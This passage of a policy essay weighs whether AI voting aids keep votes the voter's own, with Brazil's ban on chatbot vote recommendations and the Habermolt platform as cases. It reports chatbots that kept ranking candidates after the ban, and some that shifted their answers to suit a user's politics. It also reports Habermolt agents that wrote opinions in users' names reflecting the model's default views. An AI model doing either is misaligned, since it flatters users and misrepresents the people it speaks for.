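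*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) gives the clearest reason to treat aids and proxies differently. Slater imagines Landru, an AI that studies what people want and designs better laws than politicians do. Eventually the public votes to let Landru decide everything. The laws are excellent and reflect people's wishes, but Slater thinks something is missing because the public no longer authorizes them.

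If an assistant orders furniture for his employer without asking, she can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture. If she had told him to make such decisions, he wouldn't have wronged her, but she still wouldn't have made the decision herself. Slater draws on Ben Colburn's view that autonomous people are responsible for how their lives go. On this view, their choices must make their lives what they are, and they must be liable for the consequences.

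Slater infers that the public needs a regular say, and that people must know something about what they are approving and why. How often they must vote, and on how much detail, remains open. They must also have access to the reasons for an AI's proposal, though only some of them need to understand those reasons directly, because those who do can explain them to the rest.

Unlike a proxy that votes without asking, an aid gives people a chance to authorize each decision. But they can use it with almost no thought, as Nina does when she approves 26 measures with one tap. Slater thinks people can't authorize a policy if they are completely ignorant of it and the reasons for it. Tom comes closer because he can read the reasons. Slater's argument concerns the public as a whole, so a city with many voters like Tom might still authorize its school if enough people like Ruth had examined the plan and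 argued about it in public. This couldn't happen in a city where everyone voted like Nina.

The table shows how the four votes do under each view.

| What makes the vote the voter's own | Ruth reads and agrees | Tom trusts the aid's record | Nina taps "accept all" | Paul lacks a decisive fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She would stand behind how she decided (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Yes | Yes | If she is content to vote this way | Yes, until he learns the fact |
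| She responds to reasons | Yes | Slowly, over several elections | No | He can, but never got the reason |
| Nobody manipulated her (Raz) | Yes | If the aid is honest | If the aid is honest | Unless someone hid the fact |
| She understands why the vote is right (Hills) | Yes | No | No | Only in part |
| She has reason to expect a match with her values (Lafont) | Yes | If past advice matched his values | Only if she told the aid her values | Yes |
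| She chose the aims (Christiano) | Yes | If he also set the trade-offs | Only if she told the aid her aims | The plan defeats one of his aims |
| She authorized it knowing something of the reasons (Slater) | Yes | Probably | No | In part |

Only Ruth passes every test, and what she does takes time. The dispute about Tom matters most, because advice saves time mainly for people who use it as he does. The views on which he fails require understanding, which seems a better test of whether a voter is admirable than of whether her vote is her own. If we required it of everyone, we would have to say that most votes on technical measures are not the voters' own. Tom's vote seems to be his own as long as his evidence concerns his values and he would notice if the advice stopped fitting them. Nina's vote is legally hers, and perhaps hers in content, but if she never told the aid what she wanted,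 the objection to proxies applies to her almost unchanged.

### A spouse, a union card and an AI adviser

Defenders of voting aids can reply that voters have long copied a spouse or followed a union's endorsements, and nobody denies that those votes are the voters' own. Ruth, Tom, Nina and Paul each have a counterpart who uses no software and passes and fails the same tests. A nurse reads her union's reasons and agrees. A welder has followed his union's card for 20 years. A man copies his wife's ballot without looking at it. A bus driver follows a card that doesn't mention the closure of his daughter's school.

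This reply defeats any objection based only on the adviser being a machine, but it doesn't show that all these votes are the voters' own. We let the man who copies his wife's ballot vote because testing people's reasons at the polls would be unfair and dangerous, not because we think he exercised judgment. His example therefore doesn't justify an "accept all" option if that option leads many more people to vote as he does.

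The advisers also differ, first because the welder's union shares his stake, which gives him a reason to trust it. An AI adviser has no such stake, although its owner may have a lot to gain from a measure on data centers. A shared stake isn't always better evidence, since a wife who rents out apartments might be a poor guide to rent control for a husband who sympathizes with tenants. But without one, Tom has to rely on the aid's record or on what he has told it.

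An AI's record is also less reliable evidence than the welder's 20 years. Companies replace their models often, so Tom's six years of good advice may have come from several models, none of them the one advising him now. Even one model may not have a settled moral view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, and that good answers don't show moral understanding or concern. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) found that models defended their reasoning well under critical questioning, but cites related work in which the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent.

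Ruth shouldn't take the aid's skillful defense of a yes vote as strong evidence for voting yes, because the aid might have defended a no equally well. She can protect herself by judging the arguments, but Tom doesn't read them. The ability to argue for either side is useful when an aid only matches votes to values, because it has to serve people who disagree with one another.

It is also harder to hold an AI adviser to account. If a union hid the school closure from the bus driver, he could confront its officers, vote against them or leave. A chatbot has no job or reputation of its own to lose. Lazar and Manuali argue that we can hold people, but not language models, responsible for errors in the summaries they write. Paul can blame the company, stop using its product or complain to a regulator, but he has no vote in how the company runs. This makes his vote no less his own, but it does mean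 that he bears more of the responsibility for relying on the aid, and so has more reason to check it.

The number of other people who use the same aid also doesn't affect whether Tom's vote is his own, but it does affect what everyone else can learn from the result. Lafont imagines a citizens' panel that recommends a policy. People with no view follow the panel, and the policy gets 80% of the vote instead of 65%. If these followers wouldn't otherwise have voted on the question, they must cast about 43% of the votes. Opponents of the policy then seem to face overwhelming support, although many of its supporters have no opinion on it.

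A union's published endorsements can inflate support in the same way, but opponents can take those into account more easily than a chatbot's private advice. Recommending yes and no at random to people without a view wouldn't solve the problem. In Lafont's example, the policy would then get about 59%, which is less than its 65% support among people with a view. If the aid suggested that people without a view leave the question blank, the result would be 65%.

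## Will advice stay advice?

The only difference between Nina's pre-filled ballot and a vote cast by an AI proxy is that she taps "accept all" once. Someone who doesn't object to advice itself may still oppose AI voting aids because they expect the aids to stop requiring that tap.

### Two versions of the claim

In the logical version, anyone who accepts advice has no consistent reason to reject proxies. If Nina's 26 votes are acceptable, and software would have cast the same 26 without her, her tap seems to add nothing.

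Whether this argument works depends on why a person defends voting aids. If they do so because the aids produce votes that fit people's values, they will find it hard to object to a proxy that produces the same votes. Someone who values the aids for helping people like Ruth judge a measure for themselves can consistently reject proxies, but should probably reject "accept all" too.

The causal version predicts that using one design makes the next one more likely. It needs three steps:

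1. Voters find that an aid's recommendations usually suit them, so they stop checking. Copying the recommendations onto a ballot then feels like clerical work, and they welcome a pre-filled ballot.
2. Voters who never change the marks see little point in submitting them, and some miss the deadline. The company offers to submit the ballot for anyone who forgets.
3. Voters ignore the notices that tell them how the software is about to vote, so the company stops sending them.

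This prediction would be wrong if people still checked recommendations as much after years of using them, or if people who had stopped checking still insisted on casting their own votes. It would also be a weaker objection to voting aids if proxies were just as likely to appear without them, and Hidalgo did propose digital twins years before people began asking chatbots how to vote.

The whole chain is also less likely than any one step. If each of the three steps has a 60% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is about 22%. If a law cuts the chance of the second step to 5%, that falls below 2%. One reliable safeguard is therefore enough to make the full chain unlikely, as long as it stays in place.

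### Pressures toward automatic voting

The main pressure to let AI advisers cast votes is that people face more decisions than they can attend to. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the examples of a tenants' committee considering a rent increase and an online community rewriting its rules. Most of the people affected hear about such decisions only afterwards. Low and Duys want AI agents to speak for them where gathering everyone is impractical. Voters would face the same pressure if their city asked them to vote 200 times a year.

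Convenience also gives companies a reason to let the tool vote automatically. Once it fills in the whole ballot, removing the voter's final click is easy and spares the company complaints from people who missed the deadline. When investment funds had the option, they let most of their pre-filled ballots be submitted automatically.

A record of good advice also gives voters a sound reason to check less. Suppose Tom has checked 60 recommendations and found nothing wrong. If the aid were wrong more than 5% of the time, the chance of his finding no errors would have been less than 5%, so he can reasonably relax. But once he stops checking, he learns nothing more about the aid's accuracy.

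AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, could make it technically easy to submit ballots automatically wherever people vote online. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan filed with Brazil's electoral court, says that ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm before it takes an outside action with significant consequences. This safeguard is sensible, but someone who routinely confirms purchases and bookings may confirm a ballot just as quickly.

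### What holds automation back

Election law is the strongest barrier to advice turning into proxy voting, because it generally requires citizens to cast their own votes. Even countries that let one person vote for another set narrow limits. A Dutch voter can authorize another voter to vote in her place, but nobody may cast more than two such votes, and only together with their own. An AI proxy couldn't meet these conditions because it has no vote of its own, and the limit of two would stop one model from voting for millions. Changing such a law would require an open decision by parliament, unlike adding a convenient feature, which a company can do in a software update.

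Software can't enter a polling booth and mark the ballot, which is a practical obstacle to advice turning into proxy voting. But a voter can copy a chatbot's list onto her ballot without thinking about any of it. Advice can therefore replace her judgment without any new law or product, and a law against software casting votes wouldn't prevent this.

Infrequent elections slow the process too. A voter who gets 26 measures every two years and checks every recommendation wouldn't reach Tom's 60 until her third ballot, four years after her first. The company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

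VAAs have been around for more than three decades without turning into automatic voting. This is good evidence that the drift isn't inevitable, but it is weaker than it looks because the law blocked the later steps. VAAs also changed only a few votes in every hundred, so most users never got into the habit of following them. Funds had no such legal obstacle, and robo-voting spread among them for several years before levelling off at about a third of fund families. Automation can therefore spread where the law allows it and still stop well short of universal use.

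### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil restricts AI at a much earlier stage, the recommendation itself. Richter (2026) reports in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) approved the rule on March 2, seven months before the general election, to prevent algorithms from interfering with voters' free choice.

Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), companies that offer AI systems may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates or parties, even when the user asks. Their systems also may not express opinions, recommend a vote, or favor or disfavor anyone, directly or indirectly. These rules prohibit recommendations, and probably mismatch flags and pre-filled ballots, since both favor one choice over another. Summaries are harder to classify, because any summary has to mention one candidate or party first,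 which might count as prioritizing it.

The court's own AI assistant, ChatVote, is an example of what clearly remains legal. It answers questions about polling places, the election calendar, biometric registration and how to justify not voting, according to Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026).

In *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, Michelotti and Dourado (2026) quote the court's definition of AI, which includes systems that use logic to produce recommendations. Read literally, this definition might cover even a traditional VAA. But they note that the rules don't define chatbots or agents, or address AI companions or small companies with no office in Brazil. A voter who wants a recommendation could turn to one of these.

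A few weeks after the ban, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all still ranked candidates when the news agency AFP asked for the best ones, according to AFP's report in The Star, *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ChatGPT's "technically" best options included Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, who had ruled out running for president.

ITS Rio, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, ran a more systematic test for *Boca de IA* (2026). Its researchers put about a dozen questions to each of seven chatbots in March, before the ban, and again in May. They asked, for example, whom to vote for as president and which candidate was best on crime. The table shows the share of answers that ranked or prioritized candidates.

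| Chatbot | March, before the ban | May, after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The average rose by 12 points, but without Meta AI it fell from 77% to 74%. Meta had switched its chatbot to a new family of models in April, which may explain why it stopped blocking election questions. The test has so few questions that a single answer changes a chatbot's score by about 9 points. The ban therefore had little visible effect by May, but the test doesn't show that the ban backfired.

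The researchers also counted any ranking, whatever its basis. When they asked Claude for the best presidential candidate, it declined to name one, then listed the main candidates with their standing in the polls. They counted this as a ranking, though many people would call it information. Grok went further on crime and offered a "practical recommendation" that singled out Ronaldo Caiado's record as a state governor. DeepSeek declined to answer several questions about state elections and told users to consult official sources.

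A later study tested whether chatbots' answers depended on the user. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that the campaign group Eko invented a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter. Between June 24 and July 1, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI the same 25 questions for each voter. The chatbots recommended candidates and in some cases changed their answers to suit the voter's politics. The purpose of a voting aid is to adapt to the user, but the ban makes no exception for this.

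The court had few ways to enforce the rule quickly. It set no specific penalty. It could order a daily fine, but the election lawyer Diogo Rais told AFP that companies could challenge the amount. Another lawyer, Fernando Neisser, says in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* (2026) that the court can get social networks to remove a post within an hour or two because it has worked with them since 2018. It had no such relationship with OpenAI. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at ITS Rio, adds that companies would find it hard to make a separate version of a model just for an election.

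The court tried a different approach in July, when the TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) set out how internet companies, including chatbot providers, had to draw up plans for complying with the election rules. OpenAI submitted its plan on August 16. X (2026) also submitted one, which covers Grok even though a separate company develops the chatbot. The AFP, ITS Rio and Eko tests all came before these plans and so can't show whether chatbots still recommended candidates when Brazilians voted on October 4.

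### What companies promise and what Europe requires

OpenAI's plan for election questions relies on several overlapping safeguards. The company trains ChatGPT not to argue for political positions or manipulate people's opinions. It prohibits users from producing campaign messages at scale or discouraging people from voting, and it uses automated systems to detect violations. It also accepts no political advertising and links to sources. It planned to show live vote counts from the Associated Press in Brazil and the United States.

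Most of these measures are aimed at campaigns that want to influence other people, not at a voter who wants advice for herself. The plan says OpenAI's safeguards should ensure "adequate" treatment of requests for rankings and voting recommendations, which isn't a promise to refuse them. It also says another company is responsible if its app displays a ranking of candidates inside ChatGPT. Such an app might therefore give a voter advice that ChatGPT itself withholds, although the ban would apply to the app's owner too.

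Other companies have published less. Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* describes a survey that found no identifiable election policy for Grok or Meta's Llama models, and Google's information on Gemini scattered across many pages. ChatGPT and Claude had specific policies, but these left gaps on audits and on how well the safeguards work.

A policy of refusing can also achieve less than it seems to. Simon argues that the chatbots' refusals in the Hungarian test may have made the detailed guidance that often followed seem more trustworthy. The Princeton project's results from the US midterms suggest that a company can train a chatbot not to name a candidate in its first answer. But preventing a long conversation from leading a voter to a candidate is much harder, because each comparison may be acceptable by itself.

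European law regulates advice without banning it. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

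The classification depends on a system's purpose, so it fits chatbots poorly. An AI tool built to recommend parties might count as high-risk, although its makers could say they only want to inform people. A general chatbot may give the same recommendation to far more voters and still fall outside the category because it wasn't built for elections.

Other EU rules cover part of this gap. Providers of the most powerful general models must assess foreseeable risks to democratic processes, and very large platforms and search engines must assess risks to elections. But Simon points out that chatbots don't fit neatly into the existing categories. Liberties wants companies to stop giving personalized voting advice unless it is accurate, consistent and open to scrutiny. Erikson's proposal for audits is similar, but Liberties would require the advice to meet the standard before voters could get it.

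### Delegates that act without asking

Outside public elections, the law does much less to stop an AI adviser from becoming a proxy. In organizations that run on blockchains, for example, members often vote with digital tokens and can assign their votes to another account, which software may control. Election law doesn't require a person to cast those votes.

Low and Duys built Habermolt, a platform where AI agents already take part in discussions for people who are absent. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on that person's views. It looks through the open discussions on a schedule the user chooses and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It then writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed as a common position, and may propose one itself. A voting rule combines the rankings to pick a winner. Habermolt's decisions have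 no legal force, but its agents otherwise work much like proxies that vote without asking their users.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a platform after 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Users can correct almost everything their agent produces, including its notes, opinions, rankings and statements, and the platform then immediately recalculates the result. Each week, it also emails users the action by their agent that another language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

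Few people used these powers. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform, only 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have cared. Low and Duys say that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything. People would presumably check more if an agent were voting on something that affected them, such as their rent.

Still, there are signs that the agents needed checking. The opinions they wrote on their own resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a measure where 1 means identical direction). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. The agents may have been expressing the language model's usual view of a topic more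 than their users' views. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have differed from the other users.

Corrections also come too late for some decisions. If a user fixes a mistake in her agent's notes, the agent will use the new version in future, but she has to find and correct each past opinion herself. The more active the agent has been, the more work this takes. The platform also can't distinguish a corrected error from a change of mind.

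Habermolt's users show that a right to correct software may do little to protect people once the software acts first. But Habermolt was never an advisory tool, so we can't learn from its users whether advice turns into delegation.

### Which line is easiest to hold

Lawmakers who want to prevent drift could forbid recommendations, forbid pre-filled ballots, or require a human act for every ballot. The table compares where each rule would need enforcement and what it would miss.

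| Rule | Where to enforce it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | In private conversations with every chatbot | Slanted summaries, lists ordered by polls, services based abroad |
| No pre-filled ballot | In official voting systems | A list of recommendations that the voter copies |
| No vote without a human act | Where officials issue and receive ballots | A voter who approves everything unread |

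A ban on recommendations is the hardest to enforce, because Brazil's court would have to monitor millions of private conversations and decide when a comparison becomes a recommendation. The ban also takes away useful advice, as Erikson objects.

Requiring a person to cast each vote is the easiest rule to enforce, because most election laws already require it and officials control the voting process. A company that offered to vote for its customers would have to advertise the service, so regulators would soon find out. The rule needs little enforcement where people mark paper ballots in a booth. It is weakest for online voting, where an agent with a voter's login may look exactly like the voter.

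This rule would block the second and third steps toward automatic voting but still allow Nina's single tap. A ban on pre-filled ballots would prevent the single tap, and it is easy to enforce on official voting systems because the authorities only have to leave the ballot blank. Nobody could stop a private app from producing a marked sample, but voters would still have to copy each vote themselves. At five seconds each, Nina's 26 measures would take her about two minutes. She might not think about any of them, but she would have to find each one on the ballot.
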